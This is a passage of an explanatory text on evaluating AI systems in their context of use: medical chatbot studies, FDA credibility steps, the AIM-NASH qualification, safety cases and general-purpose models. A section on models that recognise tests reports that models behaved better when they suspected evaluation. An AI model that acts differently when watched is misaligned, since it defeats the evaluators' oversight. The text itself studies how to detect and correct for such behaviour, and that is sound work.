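The gap in naming conditions probably overstates the problem. One correct condition was enough to score, so a model that listed several had an advantage over participants, who listed 1.33 on average. The gap of at least 12 points in choosing an action is a fairer measure and more relevant to safety. The participants were also imagining that they were ill. Real patients might try harder, or fear and pain might make them do worse.

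Tests without real users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The simulated patients were too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions was also unrelated to that of real people. The clinics could still use simulated patients to find faults, but not to estimate how often real patients will go wrong.

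All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would do better too. They did not repeat the experiment with newer models, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

### A field study with clinicians

Trained users may get more out of the same technology. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a study at Penda Health, which runs medical centres in Nairobi. Penda had built decision trees into its record system to remind clinicians about common conditions, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of cases they saw. An early assistant based on a language model led to some improvements in care. Penda concluded that the next version had to provide support at key decisions without overwhelming clinicians with alerts, and that Penda would have to work closely with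 clinicians to get them to use it.

AI Consult used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background and flag possible errors, but clinicians made the final decisions. A study of the tool covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

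GPT-4o reduced errors among clinicians in Nairobi but did not help the British public choose the right action. The tasks and measures were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast may plausibly arise because clinicians know which facts to record and can recognise a bad suggestion, and because AI Consult did not depend on them to ask a good question. The medicines assistant's users are more like the participants in the Oxford study.

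### A disputed test of emergency advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage advice, which tells users how urgently to seek care. The service was then running on a version of GPT-5 mini. They entered 60 written cases through the website, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a friend offered reassurance (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

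In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 responses came from four written cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. If results for variants of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 64 responses provide about as much information as eight independent tests. In another 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, the service made no such errors.

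Digital Health Insights reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how the service is meant to work. Users are supposed to add details over several messages, whereas the test required the system to answer with a single letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, lenient, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply advice.

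In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 cases, without the variants, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same four emergency cases, the share of responses that were not urgent enough varied widely.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
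|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

In the free-text answers to the rewritten cases, every such "failure" was advice to get care the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24–48 hours". Many answers were conditional, such as telling the patient to check their ketones and go to the emergency department if the level was high. A doctor reviewed 23 free-text answers from across the test and considered 20 safe. The doctor also did not agree with the original study's judgment that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

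The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails its users. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and neither study involved patients. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is safe advice for someone who has a meter, uses it and understands the result. The Oxford study gives reason to doubt that most people would meet all three conditions.

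Ramaswamy and colleagues also report a finding that does not depend on the answer format. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants when a patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same patient added normal laboratory results. The banner is part of the product, so testing the model alone would have missed this fault.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend that testers script the patient's replies, so that the model can ask questions. The clinics could write a script for a patient who asks about ibuprofen and mentions warfarin only if the assistant asks about other medicines. To test the conversation separately from the records, they would leave warfarin off the patient's medicines list.

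Researchers have run similar tests on newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions about breathing problems, compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is free to all users, performs about as well as OpenAI's frontier reasoning models on the company's hardest health evaluations. Neither repeats the January test of ChatGPT Health, so it remains unclear whether the faults with asthma and the crisis banner persist.

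### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA's discussion paper proposes that developers follow benchmarking with "clinical confirmation", meaning evidence from real or realistic clinical use. Innolitics lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. A device might not need the last one, depending on its risk.

**Retrospective evaluation** runs the system on past patient inputs, which for the clinics would be old calls and messages. Unlike invented benchmark questions, these include the spelling mistakes, missing facts and odd requests of real patients. But each patient's next message was a reply to a member of staff, so the test can cover only the assistant's first answer.

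**Shadow deployment** gives the system live inputs and records its outputs, but doesn't use them in patients' care. Staff would answer each message as usual while the assistant drafted an answer that nobody used. This can reveal faults that testing on old messages cannot, such as a leaflet library that slows down at busy times, or poor answers to questions about a medicine that went on sale last month. Because patients never see the drafts, it can't show how they respond to the assistant.

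In **standardised patient interactions**, trained actors play patients and answer the assistant's questions. The team can see whether the assistant asks about other medicines and whether it notices when a vague reply hides a danger. Actors can also present rare emergencies that might not come up in a year of shadow deployment. However, an actor who has studied a script may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would.

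In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge the system's performance on real cases, with or without knowing which output came from the AI. Real cases include problems that the writers of scripted tests didn't think of, and clinicians can judge advice that has no single correct answer. But clinicians may disagree. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to reconsider 15 contested triage answers, the doctor's own recommendation fell within the original study's accepted range in only six. The FDA suggests comparing the system with a panel's consensus or a typical clinician.

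**Prospective studies**, some of them randomised trials, follow people from the time they start using the system. They can show what patients do after reading an answer and whether they fare better than they would have without it. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA notes that it may be best to measure the human and the AI together, and asks whether to compare the system with unaided judgement, delayed specialist review or no care at all. The choice of comparison could change the verdict on the medicines assistant, because a patient without it can ask a pharmacist at 2 p.m. but may have to guess at 2 a.m., when the phone line is closed.

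The order of the list is approximate. Clinicians can adjudicate the outputs of any of the other four approaches, and a session with actors comes after shadow deployment even though it exposes no patient to risk. Lenz thinks that all five are reasonable and have precedents among other devices, but that choosing sample sizes will be difficult.

The clinics' limit is one serious harm in 520,000 conversations, so a trial with 2,000 conversations would probably record no serious harm even if the true rate were 100 times the limit. A prospective study of that size is more useful for measuring common events that can lead to harm, such as patients acting on an answer without checking it.

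### Models that recognise a test

A realistic test can still mislead if the model detects that it is a test and behaves differently. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing.

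Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. But in 2025, when Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. At least part of its good behaviour in those tests seems to have depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

The 2026 triage results show how hard it is to isolate the effect of test recognition, because the required answer format can change an answer whether or not the model recognizes a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite test recognition as one reason to distrust exam-style prompts. The models they tested did respond differently to such prompts, but not in a consistent direction. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer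 freely. In the later experiment, on the original study's emergencies, the letter format made the six models as a group look safer. If models simply behaved better whenever a prompt looked like an exam, GPT-5.2 should have recommended emergency care more often when it had to choose a letter.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of test conversations, and its failure rate in those is k times its normal rate, p. The test then measures

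p × (1 − r + rk)

If r is 0.8 and k is 0.1, the measured rate is 0.28p, so the true rate is about 3.6 times the measured one. The clinics would need about 55,700 tests instead of 15,600 to support the same limit. If the model recognised every test and never failed one, no number of tests could support that limit.

The better remedy is to reduce r. Replaying real messages removes many of the clues, and shadow deployment removes more, because the inputs are live. The team can also check for the effect by running the same messages with and without typical signs of a test, such as a patient called "Test User 7" and a dead phone number. If the assistant makes more errors without these signs, its other test results are probably too optimistic.

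This check is weaker for rare situations. To find out whether an agent would hide a serious mistake, evaluators may have to invent one, and the invented scenario can look contrived. The problem is probably smaller for the medicines assistant, because many of its likely errors would come from missing facts or gaps in its knowledge, which a model cannot fix by behaving better during a test.

### Cost and ethics

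Testing with users can be cheap if the behaviour being studied is common. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, although staff and doctors' time would have added much more. The clinics have so far assumed that half of patients would act on a dangerous answer without checking it. A study of only 400 volunteers could estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points, which would make the plan much more reliable. If the result were between 45% and 55%, the clinics would need between about 14,000 and 17,200 test conversations.

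The clinics cannot ethically give real patients answers they know are dangerous. Researchers can plant errors in the answers given to volunteers with invented illnesses, if the volunteers have agreed to take part in such a study and the researchers correct the errors afterwards. Bean and colleagues also used invented scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and obtained ethics approval and informed consent. They recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed in such tests.

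During shadow deployment, the assistant might flag an emergency that staff have missed, so the team should decide beforehand who will see such warnings and how quickly. The team also needs a lawful basis for using patients' messages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to collect no more data than they need and to anonymise it early.

Measures that protect patients in a live trial can also make it less realistic. If a pharmacist approves every answer first, the trial measures a supervised assistant rather than the one patients will use alone at night. One compromise is to show the answer at once and have a pharmacist read it within ten minutes and phone the patient if it is wrong. The team can observe how patients first react, and most patients would hear of an error before it did lasting damage. This review would be too slow for a suspected overdose or severe chest pain,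 so the team should test those cases only with actors.

Patients could still be harmed by bad advice if the clinics skipped the trial. According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users of ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch, and those who received bad advice faced the same danger whether or not anyone was recording the results. The clinics could introduce the assistant at a few randomly chosen sites first and use the others as a comparison group until their turn came. They should agree in advance on the results that would stop the rollout, such as a single serious injury traced to an answer.

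## Deciding whether the evidence is enough and stating the claim

After testing, the clinics have to decide whether the results justify releasing the assistant. By then the project team will have worked on it for months and can easily come to see a disappointing result as good enough. Sponsors who follow the FDA's draft guidance on AI for drug decisions reduce this risk by setting the tests and acceptance criteria in advance.

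### Steps 4 to 7: from plan to decision

At step 4, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan that states the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk, and describes the model, its data and the planned tests. The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency before they carry it out at step 5. A reviewer's objection to a test is more useful and more believable if it is made before anyone knows the result.

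The test data must be independent of the development data, which include the training data and the "tuning" data that developers use to choose between versions. For example, a sponsor might take its test data from a different clinical trial or health system. The sponsor has to explain and justify any overlap.

A team can break this rule without training anything. Suppose the clinics' team tries ten versions of the assistant's instructions on the same 300 questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of having no failures. If the versions fail on different questions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten has none. The team would then pick that version, even though it is no safer than the rest. The 300 questions have become tuning data, and the team needs new ones for the test.

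The plan should also describe how the sponsor established the right answers and how reliable that method is. If a person works with the model, the FDA wants the sponsor to evaluate the two together.

At step 6, the sponsor reports the results and any deviations from the plan. Suppose the leaflet library went offline during testing and the clinics' team discarded the 140 conversations held without it. A reader who knows this can object that patients will also use the assistant during outages. Sponsors may submit the report to the FDA or keep it for inspectors, so the public may never see it.

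At step 7, the sponsor or the FDA may find the evidence too weak for the model risk. The guidance lists five possible responses, applied below to the medicines assistant.

| Response | Example | What the team would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence | A pharmacist checks each answer against the patient's full record before the patient sees it | How many dangerous answers the pharmacist catches |
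| Test more rigorously or add development data | Run 15,600 conversations instead of 3,000 | That the longer test also meets the pass mark |
| Add controls | A conventional program adds warnings about known interactions | That the assistant recognises which medicines the patient means |
| Change the modelling approach | Switch to another model | Nearly everything again |
| Reject or revise the context of use | Stop answering questions about doses | That the assistant really does decline them |

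Adding a human check is often the easiest of these options to specify, because a sponsor can add a reviewer to the context of use without changing the model. The check lowers the model's influence only if the reviewer would notice an error and has the power to correct it.

### Pass marks and how they mislead

The FDA leaves the acceptance criteria to the sponsor. When no universal standard exists, the Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests setting a pass mark by identifying failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and by comparing the system with an earlier version, human performance or similar systems. A team can also set an absolute limit, as the clinics did when they decided to tolerate at most one dangerous answer in 5,200 conversations.

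Some failures are never acceptable. For the clinics, one might be telling a patient who describes an overdose to wait until morning. Under the institute's approach, a single case blocks the release until the team has fixed the fault and tested again. Even sixty overdose conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5%. The retest needs new messages, because if the team adds the failed message to the assistant's instructions, the assistant will probably pass on that message but may still fail when another patient words it differently. An assistant could also pass by sending everyone to the emergency department, so the team should limit needless referrals too.

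Comparing a new version with an earlier one is practical when nobody can say what failure rate is tolerable, but it assumes that the earlier version was safe enough. Testers usually try to show that the new version is "non-inferior", meaning worse by no more than a set margin. Small losses can then accumulate over several updates. If each update may have a failure rate 10% higher than the last, the rate can more than double in eight updates, even though each one passes. Comparing each update with the original release as well would prevent this.

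The result of comparing an AI system with people depends on which people are chosen and on their working conditions. A pharmacist with ten minutes and the patient's full record is a harder standard than one taking the fortieth call of the day. Equal error rates can also hide different patterns of harm. Pharmacists tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas an AI assistant may give the same wrong answer to every patient who asks the same question.

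**Absolute limits** have the closest connection to harm, but they depend on every assumption behind them, such as the clinics' estimate that half of patients act on an answer unchecked. An average rate can also meet the limit while one group of patients fares much worse. Teams sometimes compare the limit with the observed rate, when they should use the upper end of the confidence interval. One dangerous answer in 6,000 conversations appears to meet a limit of 1 in 5,200, but the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,260.

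The clinics would do best to require all of these, since a system that passes one may fail another. Even a few of them can be hard to apply, as a real qualification shows.

### AIM-NASH, the first AI tool the FDA qualified

The FDA (2025) announced on 8 December that it had qualified its first AI drug development tool, AIM-NASH. The tool scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat buildup in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Doctors used to call the disease NASH, and PathAI, the Boston company that developed the tool, now calls the tool AIM-MASH.

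Pathologists score each liver biopsy for fat (steatosis, 0–3), inflammation in the lobules (0–3), swollen and damaged cells (ballooning, 0–2) and scarring (fibrosis, 0–4). Drug companies use the scores to decide who can join a trial and whether the treatment worked. But expert pathologists often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had reached its decision first, in February 2025. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the agreed context of use, which has five elements:

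- **Output:** a measure of disease activity based on the three component scores and the fibrosis stage, from biopsies in MASH trials.
- **Purpose:** enrolling patients in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, and evaluating primary or secondary outcomes that depend on biopsies.
- **User:** the tool is "an aid to a single central pathologist".
- **Human role:** the pathologist confirms that the sample is fit to score, checks for additional findings, and accepts or rejects each of the four scores.
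- **Equipment:** slides scanned with one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2.

PathAI had proposed a looser statement, in which the tool was an "adjunct" that helped the pathologist. That statement left out the single reader, the scanner and the duty to accept or reject each score. The company later accepted the regulator's wording.

#### What the studies found

PathAI trained the tool on biopsies from several trials, with 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. It then tested the tool on data from other trials before fixing, or "locking", the model. However, PathAI had not documented its acceptance criteria before the first of these tests, though it did so before the second. It also changed the software during the second test, classed the change as low-risk and did not repeat the whole test.

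The main clinical validation covered 1,501 cases from three trials. Panels of two experts, with a third to settle disagreements, supplied the reference scores. PathAI compared these with the scores of pathologists who used the tool and of individual pathologists who worked without it. It measured agreement using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa for pathologists using the tool could be at most 0.1 lower than the kappa for unaided pathologists.

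| Feature | Kappa with the tool | Kappa without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The tool therefore met the main pass mark on all four features and was superior on two. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern.

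The tool missed several other goals. PathAI aimed to show that it would give the same score more than 85% of the time when three sites scanned the same slide. The averages were 85.6% for steatosis, 84.7% for inflammation, 91.2% for ballooning and 86.8% for fibrosis, but only the result for ballooning was clearly above 85% once PathAI allowed for chance. The coloured overlays that show pathologists where to look also narrowly missed their target for ballooning. The tool might have been as much as 0.129 worse than unaided pathologists at distinguishing the two earliest stages of fibrosis from the rest, and that difference is outside the margin. Fewer than 1% of the cases in that study had no fibrosis.

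The EMA recorded these misses and accepted PathAI's explanations, which included small samples, differences between laboratories and the pathologist's review. It also questioned whether beating an average individual pathologist was enough, because in a trial the tool and one pathologist would replace a panel. PathAI ran a further analysis against panel scores. The tool did slightly worse than the panel but stayed within the margin, which the EMA found reassuring.

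#### How much the pathologist adds

According to the FDA, pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". In the workflow PathAI validated, however, a pathologist accepts the tool's score even if they would have scored the slide one point higher or lower. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the scores differ by two points. Scores differed by one point in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%.

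The rule is meant to keep individual habits out of the scores. But a difference of one fibrosis stage can decide whether a patient counts as having responded to a drug. The rule also helps explain why pathologists who used the tool agreed almost perfectly, since they were mostly accepting the same number.

The tool scored nearly as well alone as with a pathologist. For fibrosis, kappa was 0.636 for the tool alone and 0.653 with review, and for the other features the two figures differed by 0.003 or less. Under the FDA's risk matrix, the model's influence on the score remains high despite the reviewer. Pathologists still do work that kappa doesn't measure, such as rejecting a poor sample or noticing another disease. The EMA saw the risk that most slides would in effect get an AI score, and advised drug developers to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on who scored the rejected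 slides.

Qualification seems justified for enrolment and for most biopsy outcomes because the existing method is so inconsistent. In the study of the tool alone, individual pathologists gave the same score only 45–70% of the time, depending on the feature. The evidence is weakest for early fibrosis, so a company running a trial should make its own checks there.

#### What qualification does not cover

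PathAI (2025) describes the tool as "100% repeatable" and as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The tool gave identical scores when PathAI ran it five times on the same images, but agreement was 93–96% when technicians rescanned the slides on different days. The FDA's summary makes a weaker claim, that assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did.

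The tool is not for diagnosing patients, and Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA had not cleared it for diagnosis outside trials. The European opinion covers only the locked version and the named scanner. It does not cover using the tool to judge progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome. Neither agency's decision covers the safety of drugs that the tool helps to test.

### Safety cases

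The EMA's opinion is 71 pages long, and readers have to work out which study supports which part of the context of use. In a safety case, the authors make these connections explicit by stating a claim, describing the context in which it holds, giving an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and attaching evidence to each. For the medicines assistant, the main claim might be that serious harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in 520,000. The argument could be that this claim holds if all of the following are true.

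| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely gives dangerous answers to questions within its scope | Conversations graded by pharmacists | Graders who miss omitted warnings |
| It recognises excluded uses and refers the patient | Open and indirect requests for each excluded use | Parents who ask about "my tablets" for a child |
| Few patients act on a dangerous answer unchecked | Observation of volunteers | Real patients who are more trusting or more frightened |
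| It fails safely when a component breaks | Tests with the leaflet library offline | A fault that nobody simulated |

Laying out the argument this way exposes gaps. If the team has tested thousands of conversations but never watched anyone use the answers, it has no support for the third row and cannot make the main claim.

In March 2025, researchers at the University of York published a general pattern for such arguments, called the BIG Argument for balanced, integrated and grounded. It is balanced because it covers safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, and includes the trade-offs between them. For instance, giving the assistant more of a patient's record could make its advice safer but expose more private information. It is integrated because it connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the case, so a reader can trace a broad claim about patients down to a test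 of the model. It is grounded in established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to risk.

The pattern is harder to apply when the clinics build on a model whose inner workings and training they cannot inspect. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) extend the BIG Argument to people who put closed, general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. They note that developing these models can be more complex than context-specific methods were designed to handle, and they set out considerations for both the model ("upstream") and the product ("downstream"). They offer help with the open problems, but not a complete method. The clinics could sensibly record the developer's statements about training as assumptions and rest as much of the case as possible on their own tests and controls.

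*Safety Cases*, a 2024 report about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, sorts safety arguments by whether they rely on inability (the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting), control (safeguards would prevent the harm), trustworthiness (the AI could cause the harm but behaves well) or deference (credible AI advisers say that the system is safe). The clinics cannot argue inability, since any model that discusses doses can get one wrong. Their interaction table is a form of control, and an argument based on it requires less trust in the model than one based on thousands of good answers.

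### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers assume the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause an accident. She also pointed out that people had done little to test whether safety cases work.

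The loss of a British military aircraft supports her concern. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

Defenders reply that the bias comes from people's incentives, and would affect a checklist or a table of benchmark scores just as much. A written argument at least gives a critic something specific to challenge. Some methods make criticism part of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the people writing the safety case must record and answer "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. The last column of the clinics' table is a simple version of this. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but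 make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has argued that AI companies should publish reports on how much risk remains, because pressure to argue for safety distorts their thinking.

These replies are only partly convincing. A team can write weak defeaters that are easy to rebut, so somebody who gains nothing from the release should write them. Calculating a single figure for confidence in the whole argument doesn't solve the problem either. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods for doing this and showed that the methods could give implausible results. The strongest protection is probably the one in the FDA's step 4, because a team that has committed to a pass mark and fresh test data has less room to interpret the results in its own favour.

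### A bounded claim for the medicines assistant

Suppose the clinics' team runs 3,000 test conversations, and its pharmacists find no dangerous answers. The team could truthfully announce that "the assistant made no dangerous errors in 3,000 tests", but many patients would take this to mean that the assistant never makes dangerous errors.

By the rule of three, the result supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 if the graders missed nothing. If they caught all 29 planted errors, the team can count on them to catch only 90% of dangerous answers, so the 3,000 conversations are worth 2,700 and the limit becomes 1 in 900. The estimates of the failure rate and the catch rate each have a 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%. The team could then write:

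> We have at least 90% confidence that version 2.1 of the medicines assistant gives a dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 900 conversations. An answer is dangerous if acting on it could lead to hospital treatment, lasting injury or death. The claim covers adult patients with a current prescription from our clinics, and adults who care for them, when they ask in our app, in English or Spanish, about taking, storing or combining medicines, missed doses or side effects. It applies only while the medicines list, leaflet library and urgent-symptom filter are working. Pharmacists found no dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations based on a random sample of patients' past questions. When we planted 29 dangerous answers as a check, the same pharmacists caught all of them. The claim does not cover children's medicines, overdoses or other excluded uses, any other version, or any single group of patients.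 It is not an estimate of how many patients will come to harm.

The claim does not cover individual groups because a group that accounts for one in 40 conversations would have had only about 75 tests, enough to rule out only rates above about 4%.

The team has stated its claim honestly, but the claim doesn't show that the system meets the clinics' limit of one dangerous answer in 5,200 conversations. The clinics assume that one dangerous answer in 100 ends in serious harm. At 10,000 conversations a week, a rate of one dangerous answer in 900 conversations would therefore mean nearly six serious harms a year, when the clinics were willing to accept one. The true number could be far lower, but the team has not shown that it is.

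The clinics could run about 14,300 more conversations, for a total of 17,300, or they could begin with a pharmacist who approves every answer. If the pharmacist catches nine out of ten dangerous answers, including answers to the questions that are hardest for the assistant, a dangerous answer would reach a patient in fewer than 1 in 9,000 conversations, which is within the limit. That would be a different context of use, so the claim would have to say that a pharmacist approves every answer and include evidence of how many errors the pharmacist catches. Until the clinics have either the additional conversations or the pharmacist, they should not let patients use the assistant alone.

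## General-purpose models used in many contexts

The clinics could state a bounded claim because they knew who would use the medicines assistant and for what purpose. The developer of the underlying model knows much less. The same model might also draft contracts, answer complaints for an airline and write software for a power company, and a few of its users will want to do harm. The developer has to decide whether to release the model before most of these uses exist.

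Supporters of general evaluation argue that the decision to release a model has to rest on tests of the model itself. Defenders of the contextual approach can reply that a release has a context even without a fixed task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats who can access a model, and in what ways, as key parts of its operational context, and accepts that this will often mean widespread, open-ended use. For example, the context might be that anyone with an account can use the model through the developer's servers, with misuse filters on. This reply works better for some harms than for others.

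### When nobody can list the uses

People use general-purpose models in ways that no company has evaluated. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health. Commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit, so no sponsor has had to write a context of use for that use. If a developer doesn't test how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, perhaps nobody will before its release.

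Describing the context by access establishes who can reach the model, but not what they will ask. The clinics could estimate how often each situation arises from their past calls, and a developer often can't. For some harms this doesn't matter. The failure rate F(C) is an average of h(x, C), the chance of harm in each situation x, so it cannot exceed the highest of those chances:

F(C) ≤ max h(x, C)

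The right-hand side doesn't depend on how common any situation is. If a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, even with expert prompting and good tools, then h is zero for that harm in every situation, and testing 300 products separately for it would add nothing.

The maximum probability of harm across all situations is useless for assessing most everyday harms, because it is close to 1 for good and bad models alike. For example, there is almost certainly some situation in which a model's advice about a medicine would kill a patient. The maximum is also hard to establish, because testers have to search for the worst situation and may stop before they find it. General evaluation is therefore most useful for a few harms so severe that even one realistic way of causing them matters. Evaluators have to measure wrong doses, bad legal advice and unfair rejections in context, because how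 much these harms matter depends on how often they happen.

### Open access and downloadable weights

Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework listed four areas in which a model's capabilities could become dangerous: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and speeding up AI research. McDermid and colleagues point out that these are not hazards in the usual engineering sense. An autonomous model might acquire computing power to look for signs of cancer or to help a criminal, and on the traditional view nobody can assess the benefit or risk without knowing the application.

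If anyone can open an account, some applications will be malicious, and the developer has to plan for them. Average results can be misleading in this case. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings, each with an independent chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Testers therefore have to imitate persistent attackers as well as typical users.

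A model can be used in even more contexts if people can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. None of these controls apply to downloaded copies, which the developer cannot recall. Users can also fine-tune their copies, which may weaken the model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless.

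When a model's weights are openly released, its context of use includes every user and every modification, and evaluators can't rely on safeguards outside the model. They therefore have to test the model itself, including versions they have fine-tuned to remove its refusals. A claim that the model is safe against deliberate misuse then has to rest mainly on the model's inability to cause the harm.

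### Effects across many deployments

Some serious faults are too rare for any one deployer to notice. Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 50 million conversations. The clinics, with 520,000 conversations a year, would expect to see it about once in 96 years. A thousand products of the same size would together see it about ten times a year. Only the developer, or someone who collects reports from all the products, could recognise the pattern.

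Products that share a model can also share its mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about 1 in 10 million. If they all use one model that rejects the same applicants every time, the chance is 1 in 5. An employer testing only its own system would measure the same 20% rate in both cases.

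Raman, Shen and colleagues raised this concern about employment, education and housing in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025). They want companies that supply general-purpose models to disclose which deployers use them and in which fields. A benchmark would not reveal the problem either, because the problem depends on how many employers have chosen the same model. The context here is the full set of deployments, which no single deployer can describe.

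Small deployers also lack the means to repeat every test. A clinic can ask pharmacists to grade answers about warfarin, but it cannot recruit virologists to test whether the model would help design a pathogen. It makes sense for the developer to run such a test once and share the result, provided the result still applies to the system each deployer builds.

### One model released as two products

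On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products built on one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, Mowshowitz says the only difference between the two is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

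Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page, shows which results the company reports for each.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The general public and developers | Approved organisations |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | No score given | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | No score given | 85.1% |
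| Main protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity | Safeguards that block flagged queries or send them to less capable models | Vetting of applicants, with lighter safeguards |

The two products therefore need different evidence for the claim that they will not contribute to a biological or cyber attack. For Fable, the crucial questions are how many dangerous requests the safeguards miss and how well they withstand repeated attempts to bypass them. For Mythos, the crucial questions include whether a malicious applicant could pass the vetting and whether an outsider could steal an approved organisation's login. A low rate of harmful answers from Fable would not be evidence that Mythos is safe with the same users.

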